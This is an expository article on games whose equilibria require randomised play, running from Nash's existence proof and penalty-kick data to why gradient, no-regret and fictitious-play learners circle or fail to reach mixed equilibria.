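# Games whose equilibria require randomised play, and what happens when learning agents look for them

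## Mixed strategies and Nash's existence theorem

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A *game* consists of a set of players, a set of options for each player, and a rule that assigns every player a payoff for each combination of choices. Chess, auctions, and two shops setting their prices are all games in this sense.

In many games, each player can settle on one option and have no reason to change it. Where everybody drives on the right, for example, no driver gains by switching to the left. In other games, such as rock-paper-scissors, no set of fixed choices is stable. A player who always shows rock will soon lose to paper, and one who switches to paper can be beaten by scissors, so good players make themselves unpredictable. The American mathematician John Nash showed in 1950 that if players can randomise, every game with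 finitely many players and options has a combination of strategies in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call such a combination a Nash equilibrium.

Nash proved that the equilibrium exists, but not that players will find it by playing. This matters because computer programs now learn games by trial and error, and many standard learning methods either move away from randomised equilibria or cannot represent them at all. Much of this difficulty comes from the mathematics of randomised play itself.

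### Strategies, payoffs and equilibrium

A *pure strategy* specifies one action for every situation a player may face. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies, such as one third each on rock, paper and scissors. A pure strategy is the special case that puts all the probability on one option.

When players randomise, a player's *expected payoff* is the sum, over every combination of actions, of the payoff for that combination times its probability. Since the players randomise independently, Jiang and Leyton-Brown, in *A Tutorial on the Proof of the Existence of Nash Equilibria*, write that probability as the product of the probabilities of the individual actions. The expected payoff of a mixed strategy is therefore a weighted average of the expected payoffs of the pure strategies in it, so it never exceeds the largest of them.

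A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what the others play. A mixed strategy's expected payoff is a weighted average of the expected payoffs of the actions it uses, so some pure strategy is always a best response, and a mixed strategy can be one only if all the actions it uses have the same expected payoff. (If one had a lower payoff, the player would do better to drop it.) Any other mixture of those actions is then also a best response.

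A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. It is a *strict equilibrium* if every player has exactly one best response. A strict equilibrium uses only pure strategies, since a player who mixes between two actions has at least two best responses. A *zero-sum game* is one in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

### The penalty kick

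Penalty kicks in football provide an example with real data. The ball reaches the goal line in about 0.3 seconds, too quickly for the goalkeeper to see its direction and then move, so kicker and goalkeeper in effect choose at the same time. In *Professionals Play Minimax*, Palacios-Huerta (2003) collected 1,417 penalties from professional matches between September 1995 and June 2000, more than 90 per cent of them in the Italian, Spanish and English leagues. R is the side to which a kicker shoots more naturally and L is the other, so left-footed and right-footed kickers play the same game. Shots down the middle, 7.5 per cent of the total, count as R because professionals told him that they find the centre and their natural side about equally easy.

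The percentage of penalties that ended in a goal depended on the two choices as follows.

| | Goalkeeper dives L | Goalkeeper dives R |
|---|---|---|
| **Kicker shoots L** | 58.30 | 94.97 |
| **Kicker shoots R** | 92.91 | 69.92 |

The kicker wants the number to be high and the goalkeeper wants it to be low. Their payoffs add up to 100 rather than zero, but subtracting a constant from all of a player's payoffs doesn't change that player's preferences, so the game can be analysed as zero-sum.

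No pair of pure strategies is stable. If both choose L, the kicker scores 58 per cent of the time and can raise that to 93 by switching to R. The goalkeeper then prefers R too, which lowers the rate to 70. The kicker now prefers L, which raises it to 95, so the goalkeeper returns to L and the cycle repeats.

So at least one of them must randomise, and in fact both must, because a player facing a predictable opponent has a single best reply and the cycle starts again. Let *g* be the probability that the goalkeeper dives L. The kicker's scoring rates are

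shooting L: 58.30*g* + 94.97(1 − *g*)
shooting R: 92.91*g* + 69.92(1 − *g*)

The kicker will mix only if these are equal. Setting them equal gives 59.66*g* = 25.05, hence *g* = 0.420. Now let *k* be the probability that the kicker shoots L. The rates at which the goalkeeper concedes are

diving L: 58.30*k* + 92.91(1 − *k*)
diving R: 94.97*k* + 69.92(1 − *k*)

and these are equal when 59.66*k* = 22.99, hence *k* = 0.385. In equilibrium, then, the kicker shoots L about 38.5 per cent of the time, the goalkeeper dives L about 42.0 per cent of the time, and 79.6 per cent of penalties end in a goal.

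Palacios-Huerta found that kickers had in fact chosen L 39.98 per cent of the time and goalkeepers 42.31 per cent. At equilibrium, each player should have the same success rate on both sides, and he tested this for the 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers with at least thirty penalties each. He could reject equality at the 5 per cent level for three players, when chance alone would produce about two such rejections. Kickers as a group scored on 81.1 per cent of kicks to L and 82.7 per cent of kicks to R. Their choices also showed no dependence on their own previous kicks or on what opponents had done before, whereas people in laboratory experiments tend to alternate too much when they try to be random.

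Researchers disagree about how far this evidence supports the theory. One kicker in the sample scored 74 per cent on one side and 90 on the other in 39 attempts, and even that difference was not statistically distinguishable from luck. Kovash and Levitt argue in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax* that field studies favouring the theory often rest on small samples with little power to reject it, and their own analysis of much larger records from baseball and American football contradicts the theory. Palacios-Huerta maintains that his tests have enough power to distinguish equilibrium play from the alternatives. In *Testing mixed strategies in the field*, Sentana (2025) had junior footballers take penalties repeatedly against the same opponents and got results consistent with the theory. The averages for penalties look very close to equilibrium, but there is little evidence about any single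 player.

### What an incorrect mix costs

The *exploitability* of a strategy is how much more opponents can gain by playing best responses to it than they would under equilibrium play. If a kicker always shoots R, the goalkeeper can always dive R and hold him to 69.9 per cent. The exploitability of always shooting R is therefore 9.7 points, the gap between that rate and the equilibrium rate. For always shooting L, it is 21.3 points. An even split is better but still exploitable by 4.0 points, because the goalkeeper can dive L every time and concede only 75.6 per cent. The mix that Palacios-Huerta observed is exploitable by half a point, or one goal in two hundred penalties.

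These losses occur only if the goalkeeper notices and reacts. If the goalkeeper keeps diving L 42.0 per cent of the time, his equilibrium rate, the kicker scores 79.6 per cent whether he always shoots L, always shoots R or tosses a coin, so he gains nothing by mixing correctly.

### The indifference principle

Oddly, in the derivation above we found each player's probabilities by solving an equation in the other player's payoffs. This is the *indifference principle*: a player's equilibrium mix makes the opponent indifferent between the actions the opponent uses, so the opponent's payoffs determine it.

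In a mixed equilibrium, each player's frequencies depend on the other player's payoffs. This is hard to see in a zero-sum game, where each player's payoffs mirror the other's. Suppose a club pays its kicker a bonus that makes a goal on side L worth 10 per cent more to him than a goal on side R, while the goalkeeper's payoffs stay the same. In the new equilibrium the kicker still shoots L 38.5 per cent of the time, because that frequency still leaves the goalkeeper indifferent between the two sides. The goalkeeper dives L 54.6 per cent of the time instead of 42.0, which exactly offsets the bonus.

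Similarly, if the kicker improves so that he never misses on side L when the goalkeeper goes the other way, 94.97 becomes 100. He then shoots L less often, 35.5 per cent of the time, because the goalkeeper now guards that side more.

The principle implies that players have little incentive to keep to their equilibrium mix, which is the main reason mixed equilibria are hard to learn. A learner improves by shifting toward actions with higher payoffs, and at a mixed equilibrium no available action has a higher payoff. Near the equilibrium, payoff differences are small and favour a pure strategy. If the goalkeeper drifts from 42 per cent to 45, the kicker scores 80.3 per cent on R and 78.5 on L. That difference would take thousands of penalties to detect, and the best response to it is to shoot R every time. If the goalkeeper drifts to 40, the best response is always L. No drift makes the equilibrium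 mix of 38.5 per cent the kicker's unique best response. At a strict equilibrium, by contrast, a player who deviates loses something at once and so has a reason to return. Only the opponents' response to a deviation holds a mixed equilibrium together, and a learning method that cannot take that response into account has no reason to stay there.

It also raises the question of why a human player would bother to hit the right frequency. In 1973 the economist John Harsanyi proposed an interpretation of mixed equilibria in which nobody deliberately randomises. Each player's payoffs vary a little from one occasion to the next, perhaps because of a sore ankle or a good feeling about one side, and only that player knows by how much. In the penalty example, suppose the kicker gets a private bonus for shooting L, drawn uniformly from −5 to +5 points, and the goalkeeper gets a similar bonus for diving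 L. In equilibrium the kicker now shoots L whenever his bonus exceeds about 1.2 points and R otherwise. This is a pure strategy, and he has a strict reason to follow it. The goalkeeper cannot see the kicker's bonus, so he faces an opponent who shoots L 37.5 per cent of the time, and he himself dives L 44.1 per cent of the time. If the bonuses vary by only one point either way, the two frequencies become 38.3 and 42.4 per cent. As the range shrinks to nothing, they approach the 38.5 and 42.0 per cent of the original game. Harsanyi proved that the mixed equilibria of almost every game arise in this way, provided that different players' private variations are independent. This result is called *purification*. It means that private information can replace deliberate randomisation, since all that matters to the opponent is that he cannot predict the choice.

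### Nash's theorem and its proof

The penalty kick has an equilibrium because two equations happened to have solutions between 0 and 1. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that "every finite game has an equilibrium point." A finite game has finitely many players, each with finitely many pure strategies. The payoffs can be any real numbers, so the game need not be zero-sum.

Nash's proof builds a rule for adjusting any set of strategies that leaves the set unchanged exactly when it is an equilibrium. A theorem from topology guarantees that the rule leaves at least one set unchanged, so an equilibrium exists.

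The adjustment starts from the *gain functions*. Take any set of mixed strategies *s*, one per player. For player *i* and pure strategy *a*, compare what the player would get by switching to *a* with what the player gets now, and keep the difference if it is positive:

φᵢ(*a*) = max(0, payoff to *i* from switching to *a* − current payoff to *i*)

A gain of zero means that switching to *a* would not help. Next, add each gain to the probability of the corresponding action, and divide by the total so that the probabilities again sum to one:

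new probability of *a* = (old probability of *a* + φᵢ(*a*)) / (1 + sum of all of *i*'s gains)

Let *T* be the operation in which all players do this at the same time, producing a new set of mixed strategies. An action's probability rises if its share of the player's total gains is larger than its old probability. An action in use that has no gain becomes less likely whenever another of the player's actions has one.

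*T* is continuous, meaning that a small change in *s* produces only a small change in *T*(*s*). Expected payoffs are sums of products of probabilities, so they vary smoothly. Replacing negative values with zero can introduce a kink but not a jump, and the division preserves continuity because the denominator is never less than 1.

The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer proved in 1912 that a continuous map from a solid shape such as a disc, a cube or a triangle into itself always has a *fixed point*, a point that the map does not move. In one dimension, this is because a continuous curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge must cross the diagonal somewhere, and there the output equals the input. For higher dimensions, Jiang and Leyton-Brown give a proof that cuts the shape into tiny triangles (or their higher-dimensional counterparts). They describe each point by coordinates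 that sum to one, as probabilities do, and label each corner of each tiny triangle with a coordinate that the map does not increase there. A counting argument known as Sperner's lemma shows that at least one tiny triangle must carry all the different labels. As the triangles shrink, these fully labelled triangles close in on a point where the map increases no coordinate. The coordinates still sum to one, so none can have decreased either, and the point has not moved.

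A player's mixed strategies form a line segment if the player has two actions, a triangle if there are three, and so on. In the penalty kick, the pairs (*k*, *g*) fill a square. These sets are compact and convex, so *T* has a fixed point.

We still need to check that the fixed points of *T* are exactly the equilibria. Every equilibrium is a fixed point, because no switch helps there, so all gains are zero and *T* changes nothing.

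For the other direction, suppose that *T* leaves *s* unchanged, and look at one player. The player's current payoff is the average of the payoffs of the actions in use, so at least one of those actions has a payoff no higher than the average, and its gain is zero. The numerator in the formula for that action's new probability is therefore its old probability. Since *T* leaves this probability unchanged, the denominator must be 1, so all the player's gains are zero. Hence no pure strategy would do better than the current one, and neither would any mixed strategy, since its payoff is an average of pure-strategy payoffs. The same holds for every player, so *s* is an equilibrium.

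The proof depends on the step about the below-average action. Without it, the proof would have to allow for a set of strategies in which every action had a positive gain in proportion to its weight, so that the additions and the division cancelled out. This is impossible because the actions in use cannot all pay more than their own average.

### One application of the map

Matching pennies is the simplest game with no stable pure choice. Two players each show heads or tails. One, the matcher, wins a point from the other if the faces agree and loses a point if they differ. If the matcher shows heads with probability 0.8 and the opponent with probability 0.6, the faces agree 56 per cent of the time, so the matcher's expected payoff is 0.12 and the opponent's is −0.12.

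Always showing heads would earn the matcher 0.20, a gain of 0.08, while always showing tails would earn −0.20, which is no gain. The matcher's new probability of heads is (0.8 + 0.08)/1.08, or about 0.815. The opponent would earn 0.60 from always showing tails, a gain of 0.72, and would gain nothing from heads, so the opponent's new probability of heads is 0.6/1.72, or about 0.349.

The only fixed point of *T* is for both players to use probability one half, where every action has an expected payoff of zero. Applying *T* once from (0.8, 0.6) moves the matcher further from one half and the opponent from above one half to below it. The Euclidean distance to the equilibrium grows from 0.32 to 0.35. Nash's proof requires only that *T* have a fixed point, not that repeated application lead to it.

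### Why the proof needs mixtures

The fixed-point argument fails when players are limited to pure strategies. The penalty kick has four combinations of pure strategies, and the best replies lead from one to the next in a cycle. The best-reply map therefore sends this set of four points into itself but has no fixed point.

Mixing fills the space between the four points, so that they become the corners of a solid square. This square is *convex*, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The set of all mixed strategies is convex because any weighted average of two probability distributions is also a probability distribution. Brouwer's theorem does not hold for every shape. Rotating a flat ring by ninety degrees is a continuous motion that moves every point, whereas rotating a disc leaves its centre fixed. The ring has no fixed point because its centre is missing,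 and a convex set cannot have such a hole. The deterministic strategies alone are four separate points, which do not form a convex set, so a learning method that can represent only those has no guarantee that an equilibrium exists among them.

Nash's first proof, of 1950, uses convexity in a second way. It works directly with best responses, and because a player may have many of them, the map assigns a set of strategies to each point. Nash therefore relied on Shizuo Kakutani's extension of Brouwer's theorem, which covers such maps if each set is convex. The sets are convex because any mixture of best responses is itself a best response. Nash called the 1951 version "a considerable improvement" because it did not need Kakutani's extension.

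Neither proof gives an efficient way to compute an equilibrium. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2005), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, showed that for games with four or more players the problem is complete for PPAD, a class of search problems in which a solution is certain to exist. This means that it is as hard as any problem in the class. Chen, Deng and Teng then proved the same for two players, as Shimizu (2026) recounts in *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions*, and no fast general method is known. With three or more players, even writing down an exact equilibrium can be a problem, because some games with whole-number payoffs, including Nash's own three-man poker game, have only equilibria with irrational probabilities. Two-player zero-sum games are the main exception, because linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, solves them quickly.

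### Games that need no randomness

Most problems on which programs learn run over many steps. They are usually modelled as a *Markov game*, which has several states and in which the players' actions decide both the rewards and the next state. A *policy* is a rule giving an agent's action in each state. It is *deterministic* if it names one action and *stochastic* if it gives probabilities over several. An agent with a stochastic policy draws a new action at each step, whereas a player using a mixed strategy in the strict sense draws a complete plan of play once, at the start. A Markov game that may go on for ever has infinitely many such plans, so Nash's theorem does not apply directly. However, a closely related fixed-point argument shows that an equilibrium in stochastic policies exists as long as later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

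Several large classes of games also have equilibria in deterministic policies. One is the class of single-player games. An agent who can see the state it is in always has an optimal deterministic policy, again because an average cannot exceed its largest term, and no opponent can exploit the predictability. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, regard this as a core ingredient in the success of single-agent reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward. Methods designed for that setting could look for one best action per state, and many do.

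Games such as chess, in which players move in turn, see everything and have opposite interests, also need no randomness. If the game must end, players can find their best moves by working backwards: the last player to move picks the best final move, the player before that picks the best move given what will follow, and so on to the opening. If play can return to an earlier state, there is no last move to start from, but each state still has a single value that both players agree on because the game is zero-sum. The player to move takes the action that leads to the best value. Being unpredictable brings no advantage, since the opponent sees each move before replying. But when play can return to earlier states and the players' interests are only partly opposed, a game may need randomness even though the players move in turn and nothing is hidden.

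The last class consists of *potential games*. These have a single function, the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. The simplest case is a team whose members all receive the same reward, which serves as the potential. Leonardos and colleagues proved that Markov games with a potential always have an equilibrium in deterministic policies. They start from a joint policy that maximises the potential and replace the agents' policies one at a time with deterministic best responses. Each replacement leaves the potential at its maximum, because a best response cannot lower it. Once every policy has been replaced, all are deterministic, and no agent can gain by deviating because that would raise the potential above its maximum. The result holds even for some games containing states that are zero-sum when taken alone. It does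 require that agents be free to choose different policies. Where identical players must all behave alike, Nash's theorem on symmetric equilibria still guarantees an equilibrium, but often only a mixed one.

A potential also makes learning easier. Leonardos and colleagues showed that if each agent separately adjusts its policy in whatever direction raises its own reward, a procedure called policy gradient, the group comes within any chosen margin ε of an equilibrium after on the order of 1/ε² updates. Every agent's improvement raises the same function, which has an upper limit. The penalty kick and matching pennies can't have a potential, because four successive improvements, two by each player, lead back to the starting point, and a function can't rise at every step and return to its starting value.

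## Matching pennies: why simple learners circle the equilibrium

In matching pennies, players who always switch to their best reply jump from one pure strategy to another in a cycle. Learning programs usually move in small steps instead, raising the probability of whichever action has done better. Two such learners still circle the only equilibrium, in which each player shows heads half the time, and with any fixed step size they drift away from it.

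### Circles and spirals

Let *p* be the probability that the matcher shows heads and *q* the probability that the opponent does, and let *x* = *p* − ½ and *y* = *q* − ½. The matcher's expected payoff is then 4*xy* and the opponent's is −4*xy*.

A *gradient learner* changes its probability of showing heads in proportion to the slope of its payoff, which is how fast the payoff rises with that probability. The matcher's slope is 4*y* and the opponent's is −4*x*, so the matcher moves toward heads whenever the opponent shows heads more than half the time, and the opponent moves toward tails whenever the matcher shows heads more than half the time.

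The slope of each player's expected payoff doesn't depend on that player's own probability. So when the opponent is at one half, the matcher is indifferent between heads and tails, by the indifference principle, and has no incentive to move toward one half.

If the steps are infinitely small, *x* changes at the rate 4*y* and *y* at the rate −4*x*. The squared distance from the equilibrium, *x*² + *y*², then changes at the rate 2*x*(4*y*) + 2*y*(−4*x*), which is zero, so the learners circle the equilibrium at a constant distance.

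A real program takes steps of some size *h*. When both players move at once, *x* becomes *x* + 4*hy* and *y* becomes *y* − 4*hx*. The cross terms cancel, and the new squared distance is

(*x* + 4*hy*)² + (*y* − 4*hx*)² = (1 + 16*h*²)(*x*² + *y*²)

Each step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + 16*h*²), which is more than 1 for every *h*. The distance grows because each step follows the tangent to a circle and so ends outside it. With *h* = 0.1 the factor is 1.077, and starting at (0.8, 0.6) gives the following path.

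| Step | Matcher's heads | Opponent's heads | Distance from (½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.316 |
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.480 | 0.341 |
| 2 | 0.832 | 0.344 | 0.367 |
| 3 | 0.770 | 0.211 | 0.395 |
| 4 | 0.654 | 0.103 | 0.426 |
| 5 | 0.495 | 0.042 | 0.458 |
| 6 | 0.312 | 0.044 | 0.494 |
| 7 | 0.130 | 0.119 | 0.532 |

The eighth step would take the matcher's probability below zero. The usual fix is to set it to zero, after which the players' strategies keep circling along the edges of the square of possible strategy pairs.

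A smaller step only slows the outward spiral. With *h* = 0.01 the distance from the equilibrium grows by 0.08 per cent per step, and a full turn takes about 157 steps, so each turn is 13 per cent wider than the one before. From the same start, the learners come within reach of the edge after about 570 steps. If the step size shrinks over time, say as 1/*k*^(2/3) at step *k*, the squares of the steps have a finite sum and the spiral stops widening. The steps themselves have an infinite sum, so the learners keep circling the equilibrium at some distance forever.

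### What the averages do

In *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2000) proved that when two gradient learners play a game with two actions each, their strategies may never settle, but their average payoffs always converge to the payoffs of some Nash equilibrium.

The motion depends mainly on two numbers, one per player. Each measures how much a player's gain from choosing its first action over its second increases when the other player switches from its second action to its first. If the numbers have the same sign, as for two drivers choosing a side of the road, the learners end in a corner of the square, at a pure equilibrium. If they have opposite signs, as in matching pennies, where they are 4 and −4, the learners move along ellipses, which are circles if the game is zero-sum.

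Along an ellipse, *x* follows a cosine wave and *y* a sine wave. The payoff contains a constant, a term in *x*, a term in *y* and a term in *xy*. Over a full turn the last three average to zero, leaving the payoff at the centre, which is the equilibrium. If an ellipse extends outside the square, the learners slide along the edges until they reach one whose tangent ellipse fits entirely inside, and then follow that ellipse.

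In the penalty kick, two gradient learners who start far from the equilibrium end up circling it at a radius of 0.385. The kicker's probability of shooting L swings between 0 and 77 per cent, yet the long-run scoring rate is still the equilibrium rate. This guarantee is limited, because a goalkeeper who knew the kicker was at 77 per cent could hold him 13 percentage points below the equilibrium rate. The theorem also assumes that each learner sees the other's exact probabilities, and it covers only two actions per player.

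### Regret and average play

For games with more actions, the usual guarantee concerns *regret*, the difference between what the best single action would have earned over all the rounds so far and what the learner earned. A learner is *no-regret* if its regret per round goes to zero whatever the other players do.

No deterministic rule can guarantee that a learner does nearly as well as the best fixed action. Hartline's (2026) review, *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives a short proof. An adversary can predict each choice the rule makes, assign it a payoff of 0, and assign every other action a payoff of 1. The learner then scores nothing, while some fixed action would have scored a point in at least half the rounds. As in matching pennies, the learner needs randomness because an opponent can exploit predictable choices.

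*Multiplicative weights* is a standard no-regret method. The learner gives each action a weight and picks actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. After every round, it multiplies each weight by a factor that is larger the better the action did. If payoffs span a range *R* and there are *k* actions, Hartline's bound on the regret per round after *n* rounds is 2*R*√(ln *k* / *n*). In matching pennies, the bound is about 0.033 points per round after 10,000 rounds.

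Multiplicative weights belongs to a family called *follow the regularised leader*. At each moment, the learner plays the mix that maximises its total past payoff minus a penalty, which stops it from jumping to whichever action is currently ahead. Penalising low entropy gives multiplicative weights (entropy is highest when the mix is uniform). Penalising the sum of the squared probabilities gives a method closely related to the gradient learner above, and *Agentic Markets* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) treats gradient ascent with projection back onto the allowed strategies as a member of the family.

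In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players' regret per round approaches zero, their average play approaches equilibrium. Suppose that the matcher's average payoff over many rounds was *v*, and that neither player's regret per round exceeds *r*. Payoffs are linear in the opponent's mix, so a fixed action would have earned the same on average as it earns against the opponent's average mix. No action therefore earns the matcher more than *v* + *r* against that mix. The opponent's average payoff was −*v*, so likewise no action by the opponent holds the matcher's average mix below *v* − *r*. The exploitabilities of the two average mixes thus add up to at most 2*r*. If *r* is 0.033 after 10,000 rounds of matching pennies with payoffs of ±1, each player's average frequency of heads is within 3.3 percentage points of one half. The argument depends on *v* cancelling when the two bounds are combined,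 which happens only because one player's gain is the other's loss.

In other games, no-regret play guarantees only that the joint frequencies of the players' actions approach the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*. These are distributions over combinations of actions under which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Such a distribution can consist entirely of actions that are each worse than some other action, whatever the other players do.

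The guarantee for averages also does not extend to the *last iterate*, the strategy that a learner holds at the end. When multiplicative weights plays matching pennies with infinitely small steps, the product *p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*) stays constant, so the learners follow a closed curve. From (0.8, 0.6), each player's probability of heads swings between 0.19 and 0.81 for ever. Bailey and Piliouras showed in 2018 that with steps of fixed size, the curve becomes an outward spiral here too.

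A program can compute the average strategy and play that, as many poker programs do. This is easy when a strategy is a short table of probabilities, but there is no obvious way to average many versions of a neural network. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) gives this difficulty as one reason to seek methods whose last iterate converges.

### Why mixed equilibria do not attract learners

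Circling also occurs in other games. An equilibrium is *stable* if learners who start near it stay near it, and *attracting* if those who start close enough converge to it. With infinitely small steps, the equilibrium of matching pennies is stable but not attracting. In *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) proved that under follow the regularised leader only strict equilibria can be both. Earlier work had shown that strict equilibria are both, so in almost all finite games the equilibria that are both stable and attracting are exactly the strict ones, which excludes every mixed equilibrium.

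Their proof tracks the learners' scores, the running totals of what each action would have earned, instead of their probabilities. In matching pennies, let *s* be the lead of heads over tails in the matcher's scores and *w* the same lead in the opponent's. The opponent's current mix depends only on *w*, so *w* alone determines how fast *s* changes. Likewise, *s* alone determines how fast *w* changes. Now take a small patch of starting points in the plane, with *s* on the horizontal axis and *w* on the vertical. Changes in *s* slide each horizontal line of the patch sideways as a whole, and changes in *w* slide each vertical line up or down, like cards in a pack pushed askew. These motions distort the patch but preserve its area.

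If the equilibrium attracted everything nearby, the area of the patch around it would shrink to zero. The learning dynamics preserve that area, so the equilibrium cannot attract. They also preserve area, or volume when there are more dimensions, in any finite game, because the payoffs of a player's actions depend only on what the others do, so a player's own scores never affect how fast those scores change.

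The argument allows convergence to strict equilibria because they lie at infinity in the space of scores. As play approaches one, the best action's lead grows without limit, so a patch of scores can keep moving outward at constant volume while the probabilities approach 0 and 1. If only some players mix, or a player mixes over only some actions, the proof restricts the game to the actions in use, where the equilibrium is fully mixed and the first argument applies. Flokas and colleagues also showed that with an entropy-like penalty, any set of strategies that attracts all nearby strategies, even a cycle, must contain a point where every player uses a pure strategy.

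Their theorem concerns infinitely small steps. With fixed steps, learners spiral away from the equilibrium instead of circling it. The theorem is consistent with the result on averages, because a learner's average strategy can approach the equilibrium while its current strategy keeps circling.

### Learners that cannot see the others' payoffs

The problem extends to a much wider class of learning rules than follow the regularised leader. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell call a rule *uncoupled* if a player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategies and on that player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Nearly every practical learning method is uncoupled. Their 2003 paper, *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no uncoupled rule is sure to converge to equilibrium in all games, even if each game has only one equilibrium.

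One of their two examples comes from the economist James Jordan. Three players in a ring each have two actions, and each player wants to choose differently from the next one. At the only equilibrium, every player chooses each action half the time. Player 3 wants to differ from player 1, so by the indifference principle player 3's payoffs determine player 1's equilibrium frequency. If player 3's payoffs change slightly while those of players 1 and 2 stay the same, the equilibrium moves to, for example, (0.51, ½, ½).

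Suppose that some uncoupled rule converged in every such game. In the altered game, player 1 must stand still at (0.51, ½, ½). But player 1's rule does not depend on player 3's payoffs, so player 1 also stands still at that point in the original game. The same holds for every other value near one half, so player 1's movement does not respond to player 1's own distance from equilibrium. Likewise, the movements of players 2 and 3 do not respond to their own distances from equilibrium.

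A learning rule can correct all small disturbances only if at least one player responds to their own deviations from equilibrium. The sum of the three players' responses to their own deviations equals the sum of the system's eigenvalues, which determine whether disturbances grow or die out. All disturbances die out only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, which is impossible here because the eigenvalues sum to zero.

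The result depends on the range of games a rule must handle. Uncoupled rules that converge exist for two-player zero-sum games and two-player potential games, in which a player's own payoffs reveal the other's. The proof also assumes that a rule is smooth and responds only to current strategies, without memory. But in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell showed that uncoupled players who experiment at random and have some recall can find an equilibrium, and that recalling the last two rounds is enough to reach a pure equilibrium where one exists. These procedures search by trial and error, which can take a very long time in a large game.

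### Shapley's game: when the average fails too

Average play can also fail to converge to equilibrium. In *fictitious play*, one of the oldest learning rules, each player plays a best response to the frequencies of the other's past actions. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these frequencies converge to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, and some theorists conjectured that they do so in every game. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley published a counterexample with three actions per player. *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, a RAND memorandum (Shapley, 1963), contains the analysis.

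Each player chooses 1, 2 or 3. The row player earns a point if the two numbers match. The column player earns a point for choosing 3 against 1, 1 against 2, or 2 against 3. Otherwise a player earns nothing. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each number with probability 1/3.

Suppose that both players start with 1. The row player has no reason to change, but the column player does better with 3 and eventually switches. Once 3 is the column player's most frequent action, the row player follows. The column player then moves to 2, the row player follows again, and after six such phases they are back at the start. Each phase has to outweigh the whole history before it, so the phases get longer. Shapley found that in the long run each full cycle takes θ⁶ times as long as the one before, or nearly ten times, where θ is about 1.466 and solves θ³ − θ² = 1.

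The averages never settle because the latest phases always dominate the record. Each action's share of a player's past choices keeps swinging between 13 and 59 per cent, and the pair of averages circles the equilibrium at a distance.

Matching pennies avoids this because its cycle has only four phases. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, explain that the time average converges to an equilibrium on a stable cycle of four pure combinations, but not on longer ones. Shapley's game is the smallest two-player example of a longer cycle that no single player can leave by improving their own payoff, and Jordan's ring is the smallest overall. Biggar and Papadimitriou also prove that a cycle is stable under fictitious play exactly when it is stable under the continuous version of multiplicative weights, so Shapley's cycle is not peculiar to fictitious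 play. They give a fast test for this stability.

### Equilibria that are worth leaving

In Shapley's game, the players earn more in total by cycling than at equilibrium. Exactly one player earns a point in every round of the cycle, so together they earn 1 per round, against ⅔ at equilibrium. Both players could also do better than at equilibrium. If the row player chooses 1 or 2 with equal probability and the column player always chooses 1, each earns an average of ½ per round instead of ⅓.

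So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, show that this is no coincidence. They start from the fact that made every rule above fail: a player's payoff slope does not depend on that player's own mix, so the eigenvalues at a mixed equilibrium add up to zero. If one has a negative real part, another has a positive real part, and some disturbance grows. Otherwise all are purely imaginary, and learners circle without drifting in or out. So and Ma call an equilibrium *uniformly stable* if the eigenvalues stay purely imaginary however each player rescales its own steps. The definition covers every rescaling because uncoupled players cannot coordinate their speeds.

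They prove that if every point near a mixed equilibrium has this property, no small joint move away from the equilibrium makes all players better off. Payoffs here exclude any part that the player's own choice cannot affect, because learning rules don't respond to that part. Matching pennies has no such move, since one player's gain is the other's loss. Such a move does exist in Shapley's game and at the mixed equilibrium of the drivers' game, where both drivers would gain by leaning toward the same side.

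Suppose each player repeatedly moves a small fraction η of the way toward a *smoothed best response*, a best response with a penalty of strength β for playing too deterministically. Near a uniformly stable equilibrium, this process converges for every β if η is small enough, and as β shrinks, the strategies approach the true equilibrium at a rate of about 1/√*T* after *T* steps. In matching pennies with an entropy penalty, the process converges if η is below 0.02 for β = 0.1, or below 0.0002 for β = 0.01. Getting closer to the true equilibrium therefore takes smaller steps and more time, whereas a strict equilibrium is quicker to learn. If the equilibrium is not uniformly stable, some penalties make the process unstable however small η is.

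The result holds for any number of players, but only if the learners start close enough to the equilibrium and respond to one another's exact mixed strategies. Even then, they cannot reach many mixed equilibria, though these are ones the players might prefer to avoid.

### Learners that look ahead

Circling learners respond to the opponent's current strategy, but that strategy changes as they move. The *extragradient* method corrects for this by taking a trial step, measuring the slopes there, and using them to step from the original point. In matching pennies, this changes the factor that multiplies the distance from equilibrium at each step from √(1 + 16*h*²) to √(1 − 16*h*² + 256*h*⁴), which is less than 1 whenever *h* is below ¼. With *h* = 0.1, the distance shrinks by 7 per cent per step, whereas plain gradient learning increases it by 8 per cent. After a hundred steps from (0.8, 0.6),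 both players' probabilities are within 0.0003 of one half.

The extra measurement doubles the work. *Optimistic* methods avoid it by reusing the previous slope. They step along twice the current slope minus the previous one, which assumes that the slope will keep changing as it just did. With *h* = 0.1, the distance eventually shrinks by about 11 per cent per step.

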